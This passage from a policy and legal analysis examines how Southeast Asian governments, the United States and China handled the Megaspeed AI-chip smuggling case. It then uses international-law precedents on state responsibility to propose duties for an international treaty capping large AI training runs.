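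According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), the American inquiry began in 2024, when the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company together and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

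*Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce halted its Megaspeed inquiry in 2025 and passed it on after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the investigators and said a senior Commerce official had agreed to it. Commerce officials replied that nobody senior had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from prosecutors. Such a request would be unremarkable, since regulators often stand aside for criminal cases, and both accounts could be true.

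Singapore's police also investigated. They found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

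In November 2026 the case drew wide attention, and the three governments had to explain their actions within days of one another. On November 10, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans in Singapore's own inquiry the year before. On November 13, Malaysia's trade ministry said that it had not cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there had been no indication that chips had left and no formal request, but that Malaysia would cooperate. The American departments published their timeline on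 November 16.

On November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The department did not state that any diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Reuters identified one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to defend itself. Nobody had reported criminal charges against Megaspeed by then.

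The next day, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law. He also said Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

Malaysia said it was waiting for a request, Singapore said the Americans had told it little, and the Americans pointed to an inspection they had conducted jointly with Singapore. All three statements could be true, because agents can inspect a building with local police without telling them what the case is about. Outsiders so far have only the governments' press statements. The governments could settle much of this by publishing when each asked for help, what it asked for and what it received, without revealing the evidence.

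### Malaysia

The United States was pressing Malaysia well before this. In March 2025 Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, said the Americans wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that he had formed a task force with the digital minister, Fortune (2025) reported. In June the trade ministry looked into the reports about the engineers with hard drives and found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). That finding may well have been correct, but it did not address the main concern, because the engineers were accused of using chips that stayed in Malaysia.

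In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, but it still requires no licence to import them. On June 5, 2026, customs officers enforcing the permit rule found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On October 15 they found another 30, worth 49.5 million ringgit. In both cases the shipper had described the servers as components, and the cargo was passing through Malaysia to another Asian country. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that the customs service linked both shipments to one syndicate and to at least five cases in all. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026) adds that officials would not name the servers' origin or final destination.

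The seizures indicate that Malaysia has at least some means of enforcement. Its officers opened falsely labelled cargo in a zone designed for quick transit and recognised what was inside, though they may have had a tip. How much they missed is unknown. The two shipments were worth about $25 million, less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade figures for the previous two years. The permit may have driven most smugglers elsewhere by 2026, or the officers may have caught only a small part of what passed through.

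Malaysia could fairly say it had no duty to stop the chips before July 2025. Since then it has had its own law to enforce, though still no international obligation. Its claim to lack information is weaker. The government does not know who uses its data centres because it has chosen not to require the centres to report it, and waiting for a foreign request does not help when most of the records are in Malaysia. This incapacity is avoidable because a reporting rule would cost little compared with searching cargo.

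Malaysia's government has a strong financial motive not to ask who is renting the chips. In the first half of 2026 it approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data-centre investment, 43.9 percent of all the investment it approved, compared with 0.4 percent in 2021. Fudzilla quotes one investor in AI servers for Chinese and regional clients, who said that people were moving fast before the regulators caught up. Malaysia's rules are strictest about chips that leave the country, which earn it relatively little, and loosest about the customers who rent them, who earn it a great deal. These rules are what one would expect from a government protecting its revenue, but also from one that did what Washington asked, since Washington was worried about shipments and generally permitted the rentals.

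The same investment also gives Malaysia a reason to enforce. Bankers told Teoh that the November revelations had stalled about half of the financing deals for new data centres, because nobody could build them if the United States stopped selling chips. One banker said no lender would finance a company once the Americans began to investigate it. In terms of the extended version of Wolford and Rider's model, Malaysia benefits greatly from tolerating violations but also faces the threat of a large penalty, so a small change in either could change what the government does. The record up to November 2026 fits a government that tightened its rules step by step under pressure and avoided learning more than it had to. It does not show that officials knew of particular violations and let them happen.

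### Singapore

Singapore has been the clearest of these governments about its legal position. In February 2025, members of its parliament asked why Singapore accounted for such a large share of Nvidia's sales. Minister Tan See Leng replied that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue and went mainly to large companies and the government (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that Nvidia had billed 22 percent of its sales to entities with operations in Singapore but had sent nearly all of those goods to other countries.

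Both ministers said that Singapore enforces export controls that groups of countries have agreed on, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods, but is not legally obliged to enforce those that a single country imposes. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), Balakrishnan noted that any of the world's 200 countries could issue such measures. He added that Singapore would not tolerate evasion or false declarations, and would examine the data more closely if a trading partner raised concerns.

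The claim to have no duty is legally sound. It is not a claim to be weak, and Singapore has shown that it can act when it sees a reason to. The same month, prosecutors charged three people with lying about where Nvidia servers worth millions were going. By June 2026, the authorities had charged a fourth executive in an investigation of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors did not need American law for this, because a company that deceives its supplier about where goods are going may be committing fraud under Singapore's own law.

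But that approach catches only smuggling that involves a lie covered by Singaporean law. It could miss a company that buys chips honestly, installs them in Malaysia and later sells them to someone in China. Singapore's customs officers would never see the chips, so the government would have to rely on invoices, company registers and bank records. It would also need to know which of many thousands of trading companies to investigate.

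This makes the argument about information more believable for Singapore than for Malaysia. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the United States had told the government of any Singaporean involvement in the case behind a March 19 indictment over AI technology diverted to China. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, replied that the Americans had not approached Singapore to share information about it. He also said, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026), that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws". The second statement weakens the first, because a government has less reason to seek information about an offence it does not regard as its business.

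Singapore has reasons both for and against strict enforcement. It profits from being an easy place to run a trading company, but it also needs American chips for its own economy, and its ministers often mention the country's reputation for clean business. It seems willing to enforce its own laws but not to go beyond them. The enforcement mechanism now under discussion might extend that willingness. Singapore's readiness to discuss one does not prove that it could have gone further earlier, since the Americans may also be offering information that they withheld before.

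### Thailand

In May 2026, American authorities publicly flagged a Bangkok company for allegedly helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Fulcrum, a Southeast Asia analysis site, reports that the company had ties to Thailand's national AI programme. The United States added Megaspeed's Thai arm to its Entity List in November.

Fulcrum's article argues that for many governments in the region "the real constraint is not political will but institutional capacity". Regulators there often lack the expertise to trace who owns a company or to check what happens inside a fast-growing number of data centres. That is a reasonable account of Thailand, but the article supports it by describing how hard the work is and gives no figures on Thai staff or inspections. It doesn't excuse the whole region, since it treats Singapore as much better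 equipped and Malaysia as quicker to act.

The Bangkok company's ties to a national programme may have given officials who worked with it a better chance than most of noticing that servers were missing, and a reason not to make trouble for a partner. Alternatively, the company may have used those ties to reassure everyone, including Thai officials. Thailand had no more duty than its neighbours to enforce the American controls, and the public evidence is too thin to show whether it lacked the means, the information or the will.

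### The United States by the same standard

The United States, which wrote the rules, has also had trouble enforcing them. The Supermicro case concerns employees of an American company. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China from a company in El Monte, California, through freight firms in Malaysia and Singapore. These chips were under American jurisdiction before they reached Southeast Asia.

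The United States can't say it lacked a legal basis, since these are its own laws. It also had more information about Megaspeed than anyone except perhaps Nvidia. Commerce suspected the company in 2024, asked for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected it in June. It took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

A staff shortage is a poor explanation for that delay. More money for the Bureau of Industry and Security would pay for inspectors to check whether chips are still in the data centres that bought them, which is slow work abroad, but listing a company takes much less work. A committee of officials from several departments can do it on the basis of risk, without proof that chips reached China and without advance notice or public comment. Faisal (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* that Megaspeed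 was the first addition to the list since October 2025.

*美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) recounts reports by the Financial Times and other outlets that Commerce had held back the Megaspeed listing. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce's handling of the case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). Commerce acted after two weeks of intense criticism. If a Southeast Asian government had behaved this way, American officials would probably have called it unwilling. Commerce may have had a legitimate reason to wait, since prosecutors may have asked for no public action while they gathered evidence, though Nvidia's refusal to sell had presumably already alerted Megaspeed.

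The two departments defend their record by saying that under the current administration prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six smuggling investigations, and that penalties in export-control cases have risen eighteenfold. These cases are evidence of real effort, but they don't show what share of the smuggling that effort stopped. A few very large cases could also account for most of the rise in penalties.

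The United States has also changed which chips China may buy legally. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington restricted them in April 2025. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over the next three months. Washington then let H20 sales resume, and Epoch AI observed in April 2026 that the controls had, on paper, loosened again. Permitting sales is not a failure to enforce, and it may reduce smuggling by giving buyers a legal alternative. Epoch AI reports that grey-market demand seemed to fall when the restriction ended. But a host state asked to give up revenue for these controls can point out that the United States has relaxed them when it chose to.

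The United States' reluctance to share information raises a similar problem. If Singapore is right that it received little help, the United States made it harder for a capable partner to act. US officials may have wanted to protect a criminal case or an intelligence source, as governments apparently did when investigating the Khan network. Whatever the reason, a host state has a better excuse for failing to act if it was never told what to look for.

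### China

The Chinese government has no reason to pretend that it tried and failed to stop the trade in smuggled chips. It opposes the American controls and has no duty to help enforce them. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, and some of the buyers are public bodies. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry.

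No published evidence settles whether the Chinese government played any part in the smuggling. Reuters reported that American intelligence agencies were still trying to establish how Megaspeed's former chief executive was connected to China's Ministry of State Security, and that two sources thought she had probably passed on information without being a trained spy. Beijing rejects the allegation.

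China has shown that it can restrict chip imports when it wants to. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing limited imports of the chip. Its customs service also recorded the $3.8 billion in servers from Malaysia that Malaysian statistics mostly miss. If China signed a treaty requiring it to account for advanced chips entering the country, it would struggle to argue that it couldn't count them.

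## When a company's violation is the state's responsibility

A government that wants a company to exceed a training cap can order it to do so, help it, or learn of the plan and not intervene. The resulting AI model may be the same in each case, but under general international law only the order clearly makes the violation the state's own act. Attribution is the legal term for treating a person's or company's conduct as the state's. If the violation can't be attributed to the state, the accusers have to show instead that the government neglected a duty of its own.

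### Ordering, helping and tolerating

Much of the research on how states use private actors is about hackers. Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) describes three relationships. In delegation, the state tightly controls the private actor, as it might a contractor. In orchestration, it gives money, tools or encouragement to people who share its aims and lets them decide how to act. In sanctioning (in the sense of approving), the loosest relationship, the state knows what private actors on its territory are doing and could stop them but chooses not to.

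Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) divides the same range into ten steps. On the lowest, a government forbids attacks on other countries and helps to stop them. On the second, it forbids them and cooperates but cannot stop them. On the third, it knows about them and will not act. On the next four, it encourages, supports, coordinates or orders attacks by private attackers. On the top three, government hackers take part. A government that feigns incapacity is on the third step or higher but claims to be on the second.

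Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, need little from a government that tolerates them. In May 2021, an attack by the DarkSide gang led an American company to shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half the East Coast's fuel. President Biden said that there was no evidence the Russian government was involved, but that the criminals were in Russia and its government had some responsibility to deal with them. Eight months later, Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged members of another gang, REvil, and said it had acted at the Americans' request. Russia was evidently able to find such people, at least after being told whom to look for.

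### When a company acts for the state

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, published the standard rules for attributing conduct to a state in 2001. Courts treat several of these rules as binding on every state, although they are not a treaty. Under the rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials and agencies, but for a company's conduct only in particular situations, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

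Courts have disagreed about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for the group's acts. In the 1980s the United States paid, armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this support made the contras' abuses American acts. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled in 1986 that the United States was responsible for the support it had given but not, in general, for what the contras did. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the Americans had "effective control" of the specific operations in which the abuses took place. Neither heavy subsidies nor general control over a force that depended on them was enough.

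In 1999, the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia set a less demanding test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces because it not only financed and equipped them but also helped plan and supervise their operations. The test did not require proof that Yugoslavia had ordered any particular act. The Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding which laws of war applied in order to judge one man's guilt, not what Yugoslavia owed to another state.

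In 2007, the ICJ ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide at Srebrenica. Belgrade had paid many of the Bosnian Serb officers. The Court kept the effective control test and rejected overall control as too loose for attributing acts to a state. It found that Serbia had not committed the genocide, but had broken the Genocide Convention by failing to prevent the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims (Morgan-Foster and Savoie 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*).

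A government that merely tolerates an AI company's violation meets neither test. The United States did far more for the contras than tolerate them, and it still escaped responsibility for most of what they did. The Yugoslav tribunal's looser Tadić test still required a state to be involved in planning and supervision. A government that orchestrates a violation might have enough control to meet that test but not the stricter Nicaragua one. Under the Nicaragua test, it would then be responsible only for the help it gave.

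Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's violations. The Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless it exercises public powers, serves as a device for fraud, or receives orders through the state's shareholding. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible for a seizure of property by its national oil company because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure.

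A state can also take on responsibility for private conduct afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and the Iranian authorities decided to prolong it. The ICJ held that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. According to the Commission, the state has to accept the conduct as its own, and praise is not usually enough.

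The accusers have a stronger case if any official played a part. An inspector who warns a company of a visit acts for the state if he uses his official position, even if he disobeys orders. A government also can't avoid responsibility by treating its agencies as separate, because the Commission counts the conduct of every ministry and police force as the state's. A government would therefore struggle to plead ignorance of a training run that its own security service had reported. It also can't argue that its national law gave it no power to act. These rules help against a government that has weakened its own laws, but the accusers still have to find out what the officials did or knew.

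### Failing to take care

Serbia's breach illustrates the other route to responsibility, in which a state answers for neglecting its own duty of effort, or due diligence. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the ICJ said that when a state has failed to regulate companies, the question of attributing their conduct to it does not arise. The accusers then don't have to show that the state controlled the companies, and can concentrate on what the government knew and what it could have done.

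Corfu Channel is the classic case on a government that says it did not know. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and Albania denied knowing about them. The ICJ ruled in 1949 that control of a territory does not by itself prove that a government knew what happened there, or oblige the government to prove its innocence. But because such a government also controls access to the evidence, the injured state may rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it leaves no reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there in normal weather. The Court inferred from this evidence that Albania had known about the minelaying.

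Albania's limited means hardly mattered, because the Court required little more than a warning. The judges accepted that if someone had laid the mines at the last moment, Albania might have had no time to alert shipping in general. But a lookout post had reported the British ships nearly two hours before the first explosion, so the authorities had time to warn those ships.

In the genocide case, the ICJ also held that a state's duty to prevent begins when it learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. A state cannot excuse doing nothing by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. The Court nevertheless awarded Bosnia no money, because nobody had shown that Serbian efforts would have prevented the massacre.

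The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) dealt more directly with small states and private companies in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on mining the deep seabed beyond national waters. A company may mine there only if a state sponsors it. Nauru had offered to sponsor a company but then worried that an accident could cost more than the country could pay. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Nauru had fewer than 10,000 people and an annual economic output of $34 million.

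The judges held that a sponsor must do its utmost to make the company obey but does not guarantee that it will. The sponsor needs laws, regulations and administrative measures, which may include active supervision. A private contract with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders might never see it. If the company causes damage, the sponsor is liable only if its own failure contributed, and the accuser must prove that it did. If the sponsor did everything it should have, it owes nothing, even when the company cannot pay. The judges suggested a trust fund to cover such losses.

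The ITLOS judges refused to set a generally lower standard for poor sponsoring states. They reasoned that a lower standard would let companies from rich countries escape strict rules by setting up subsidiaries in poor ones, and that sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. Poisel, in *Deep Seabed Mining*, concludes that the opinion sets the highest standards of diligence for every sponsor, whatever its finances. That is right about the main duty, but the judges made some allowance for states with limited means. Sponsors must take precautions against uncertain risks "according to their capabilities", which the judges said depends on the scientific knowledge and technical capability a state actually has.

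The climate opinion makes the largest allowance for limited means. If a government lacks the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it, its failure to prevent harm may not be a breach. But it must actively seek the information it can get and use whatever means it has, and its obligations increase as its economy grows. The ICJ also said that limited means "cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption". This comes close to separating genuine from avoidable incapacity. A government might be excused for lacking power meters it could not afford, but it would be hard to excuse one that failed to install meters it had been given.

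The two opinions differ partly because they concern different kinds of activity. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so even the poorest has a duty it cannot avoid, but a country that can't supervise a seabed miner can decline to sponsor it. Hosting a very large AI data centre is more like sponsoring a miner, which is an argument for holding every host to the same standard. That argument is weaker when smugglers have assembled the data centre in secret, because the government never chose to host it.

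Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, and it's unclear how far either opinion would apply beyond its subject. The ICJ required a high standard of care for the climate because the science on emissions is settled. Governments have no comparable agreement about the danger of a particular training run, so customary law might require much less of them. Treaty parties could address this by agreeing in advance that runs above the cap are dangerous enough to require strict care.

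### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

States have accepted a much stricter promise for activities in space. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they bear international responsibility for "national activities" there, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The wording was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. The general rules allow for this kind of promise, since the Commission says that a state is not responsible for private conduct outside the listed situations unless it has given a specific undertaking or guarantee.

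Many lawyers conclude that if a private company breaks the treaty, the state has broken it too, however careful its officials were. Others think Article VI mainly requires the state to supervise companies carefully. The treaty also doesn't define "national activities", which could mean activities by a country's citizens, activities from its territory, or both. No international court appears to have settled either question.

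In December 2017 the American communications regulator refused to approve four satellites from Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because they might be too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them the next month anyway, on an Indian rocket, and later agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. The satellites did no damage and no other state made a claim. On the stricter reading of Article VI, the United States was responsible for the activity even though its regulator had refused approval.

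Article VI makes no allowance for a state's limited means. General international law still offers a narrow defence, force majeure, when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible for a state to keep its promise. A state cannot use this defence if its own conduct produced the situation, so a government that had left its inspectorate unstaffed for years would have trouble relying on it.

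### One training run under five standards

Suppose a company rents 20,000 advanced chips in a member state and trains a model for four months, using four times the computation that the treaty allows. The government owns 30 percent of the company. The government's energy ministry receives hourly readings of the site's power use, which is about 28 megawatts if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. After two months, another party to the treaty sends a letter naming the site. When the model is released, the science minister praises it, and the government says it did not know how large the run was.

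| Standard | What the accuser must prove | Effect of "we did not know" |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | The government told the company to exceed the cap, or directed this particular run | A strong defence if true |
| Overall control | The government helped to plan and supervise the company's training work, besides funding it | A weak defence, because the accuser need not show an order for this run |
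| Later adoption | The government accepted the run as its own afterwards | No defence |
| Due diligence | The government knew or should have known of the risk, and failed to do something it reasonably could have done | A defence only if it could not have been expected to find out |
| A rule like Article VI, read strictly | The run took place, exceeded the cap and counts as a national activity of that state | No defence, and perhaps a sign of poor supervision |

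The shareholding and the minister's praise look suspicious but prove little. To show control, the accuser would need something like a message from the ministry telling the company to exceed the limit, or minutes of meetings where officials helped plan its training programme. To show adoption, it would help if the government had put the model into military service and announced that the company had done the work for the nation. Quietly using the model would be weaker evidence, because a government can use a product without accepting responsibility for how it was made.

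The accuser has a better chance with a due diligence claim. The power readings serve the same purpose as Albania's lookouts, but they are less conclusive because they showed the energy ministry only that a large data centre was busy, and a site that answers chatbot queries all day can be just as busy. The letter matters more. It gave the government a specific reason to look, and asking the company for its records would have taken almost no effort. If the government did nothing for the remaining two months, it would struggle to defend itself.

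A poorer government, with no power readings and only two qualified engineers, would have a good excuse for the first two months. After the letter arrived, it too could have asked the company for records and the other parties for engineers. Its limited capacity would explain why it couldn't understand the records on its own, but would not excuse it for failing to request them.

To get compensation for damage, the accuser must usually also prove that proper care would have prevented it. The government could reply that the company would have falsified its records or moved the training run elsewhere anyway. Under general international law, the accuser can still get a finding of breach without showing any damage, but a finding that takes years will do little about a model the company already has.

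Under a rule like Article VI, most of this argument disappears. The accuser has to measure the run and connect it to a state, but doesn't need to know who read which letter. Connecting the run to a state may still be difficult if the company is registered in one country and the chips are in another.

### Duties for an AI agreement

An AI treaty could combine the strict responsibility of space law with the more forgiving rules on seabed mining. In plain words, its main duties might read as follows.

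1. No one may carry out a large training run in a party's territory without a licence from that party. A company based in another party's territory also needs a licence at home.
2. While a licensed run is under way, the party that hosts it measures how much computation the company uses and keeps the records for international inspectors.
3. If a licensed company exceeds the limit, the violation counts as an act of each state that licensed it, whether or not the government knew.
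4. If someone carries out a run without a licence, the host state is in breach unless it can show that it made the checks listed in the treaty.
5. A party that receives a specific warning inspects the site within ten days and reports what it found. Failing to do so is a breach in itself.
6. A party does not license a run that it cannot supervise. It may ask the treaty's inspectors to supervise the run on its behalf.

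The third duty is strict because a government that issues a licence knows who the company is and where its chips are, and can refuse to issue it. The fourth is milder because even a careful government may miss a hidden site. But it reverses the burden of proof by requiring the government to produce its inspection reports, chip register and customer records, so that foreigners don't have to prove what it could have done. A genuinely weak state could meet this duty if the treaty required only a few checks and provided funding for some of them.

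If the host state and the company's home state both had to license a run, it would be harder for them to blame each other, as governments did to some extent over Megaspeed. The ITLOS seabed opinion provides a model. It held that when several states sponsor the same company, each is normally liable for all the damage.

The fifth duty deals with a government that promises to investigate and then delays. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a treaty can define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, so nobody has to prove what the government was hiding. In the seabed regime, too, sponsoring states have some direct duties, and they can't escape liability for damage caused by breaching those duties by showing that they supervised the company well.

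The second duty depends on whether anyone can measure a training run reliably. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to check large-scale AI work: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. They expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation. For some time, a government might supervise in good faith and still miss a violation, which makes it harder to justify holding that government strictly responsible for licensed companies.

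### Why governments might refuse

States may not accept responsibility for companies they do not run. When they agreed to Article VI in 1967, very few private companies were active in space, so the promise was easy to make. AI companies already exist, and some have more money and more specialists than the ministries that would supervise them. The seabed opinion suggests that governments might refuse strict liability. The company Nauru sponsored signed its exploration contract within months of the ruling that sponsors had no such liability. If the judges had decided otherwise, Nauru might well have dropped the plan.

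Drafters could make the duty less burdensome by applying it only to the few companies that train the largest models. Governments could also require those companies to carry insurance, as many do with satellite operators. But insurance pays for damage and does not restore a military advantage that a rival has lost. A government that expects to want its companies to exceed the cap will also object to the duty, however light it is. The other parties might treat its refusal as evidence of that intention, though an honest government could also refuse because it fears its companies will exceed the cap against its wishes.

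Supervision could also give governments more access to companies and more influence over them. Officials who check training runs may see a company's methods and learn what its unreleased models can do, and a government that can withdraw a licence can ask for favours. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting it to very large amounts of computation and using methods that reveal little about the models. Those limits would protect companies from foreign inspectors better than from their own government, which could always find other reasons to demand access. Closer supervision would, however, help the other parties to an agreement, because a government with officials inside the laboratory could hardly claim that it did not know about a violation.

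Perhaps the most serious objection is that strict responsibility gives a state a reason to hide violations it finds. Under due diligence, a regulator that finds and reports a violation shows that it is doing its job. If the violation counts as the state's own act, however, reporting it means admitting that the state broke the agreement, so ministers may prefer a regulator that finds nothing. Drafters could reduce this problem by treating a violation much more leniently when the government reports it promptly and stops the run. The report would have to come before any warning from another party, or a government could wait to see whether anyone had noticed.

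## Third countries as a route around an agreement

A treaty can hold each member responsible for the training runs it licenses, but a company can train in a country that never joined. The company's home government can then say that it has no power over a data center abroad, and the host government can say that it never promised anything. A third country here means any country other than the one that gets the forbidden AI model and the one the model threatens. It may or may not be a member of the treaty, and it often earns money by not intervening.

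### Chips, rented computing and laboratories abroad

Customs officers in an intermediate country can see smuggled chips arrive and leave, but they see much less of what happens in between. A commentary from Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) points out that checks at entry and exit are fairly good, but smugglers can relabel and reroute goods inside warehouses. The exporting country knows the first buyer but can't follow the chips after that. Officials at the destination may see exactly what arrives, but their government won't report it if it wants the chips.

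The transit country can stop a shipment, and the exporting country can refuse further sales to a buyer whose chips disappear. The destination country gains most if neither acts, but the transit country also earns fees, and the exporting country's manufacturers get paid wherever the chips end up.

If a company rents computing in a third country, nothing passes through customs. The data centre's operator knows who is paying, and the host government can find out by requiring operators to report their large customers. The host government can also cut off the power. The customer's home government can see the payments and question the staff. The country that sold the chips can learn the least, unless it attached conditions to the sale. The host gains investment and rent by not interfering, and the home country gets a model without hosting the training run.

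A rule about goods can easily miss this route, and American law is an example. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency does not count cloud computing services as exports. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the agency regulate remote access to controlled chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

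This route may be very large. The think tank IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. That number of chips is roughly Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The rentals are mostly legal, so the figure measures how much computing a treaty would have to cover, not the number of violations.

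The Senate's version of the bill covers only customers who rent bare machines. IAPS recommends also covering managed services, where the provider runs more of the software, because the same customers could train a model there. Another bill, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. That would help a provider that wanted to report misuse, but one that relied on a suspicious customer for revenue could stay silent.

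A company can also move its researchers to a foreign subsidiary or to a laboratory under a local partner's name. The home government can see money and staff leave, and it has power over the parent company. The host government registers the new firm, issues the visas and could close the firm. The host gains scarce experts, and the home government may gain from the move too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, warns that treaty members could secretly work with outsiders by moving research to unmonitored places.

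A government that wanted to notice such moves could easily do so, because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, as estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Joint ventures make responsibility less clear, because each government can treat the project as the other's. *Courting the “compute neutrals”* (Seer and Tseng) gives the example of a large data centre that Malaysia's YTL developed with the Chinese company GDS.

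### Members and outsiders

A member that allows a forbidden training run is responsible for it under the treaty. A non-member that allows the same run does not breach the treaty, because a treaty cannot create obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The non-member may still have the general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, but without an agreed cap, that duty is hard to apply to a training run.

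A country outside the agreement is an easier host for a company that wants to violate it, because the government there needs no excuse for failing to enforce it. A member country is likely to have more chips but also more inspectors. Treaty rules can make these options less attractive by keeping chips away from non-members or by holding the company's home government responsible wherever the company operates.

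The most detailed draft of an AI treaty is by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on non-members but would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to do so. A member could meet that duty by doing nothing while others acted.

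### Trade rules for non-members

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Under the amended text, UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the first group of ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to them in 1993. The original 1987 text had banned exports only by members with the special status for developing countries. The amended version extended the export ban to all members and added newer chemicals. Members also agreed not to subsidise exports of plants or equipment that would help non-members make the chemicals.

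One further clause lets an outsider trade normally if the members determine that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data showing this. Another treats a member as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so a state can't accept only the easy controls and keep a member's trading rights for every chemical.

Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol. The trade rules gave them a reason to join, as did money for poorer countries and the arrival of substitutes, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

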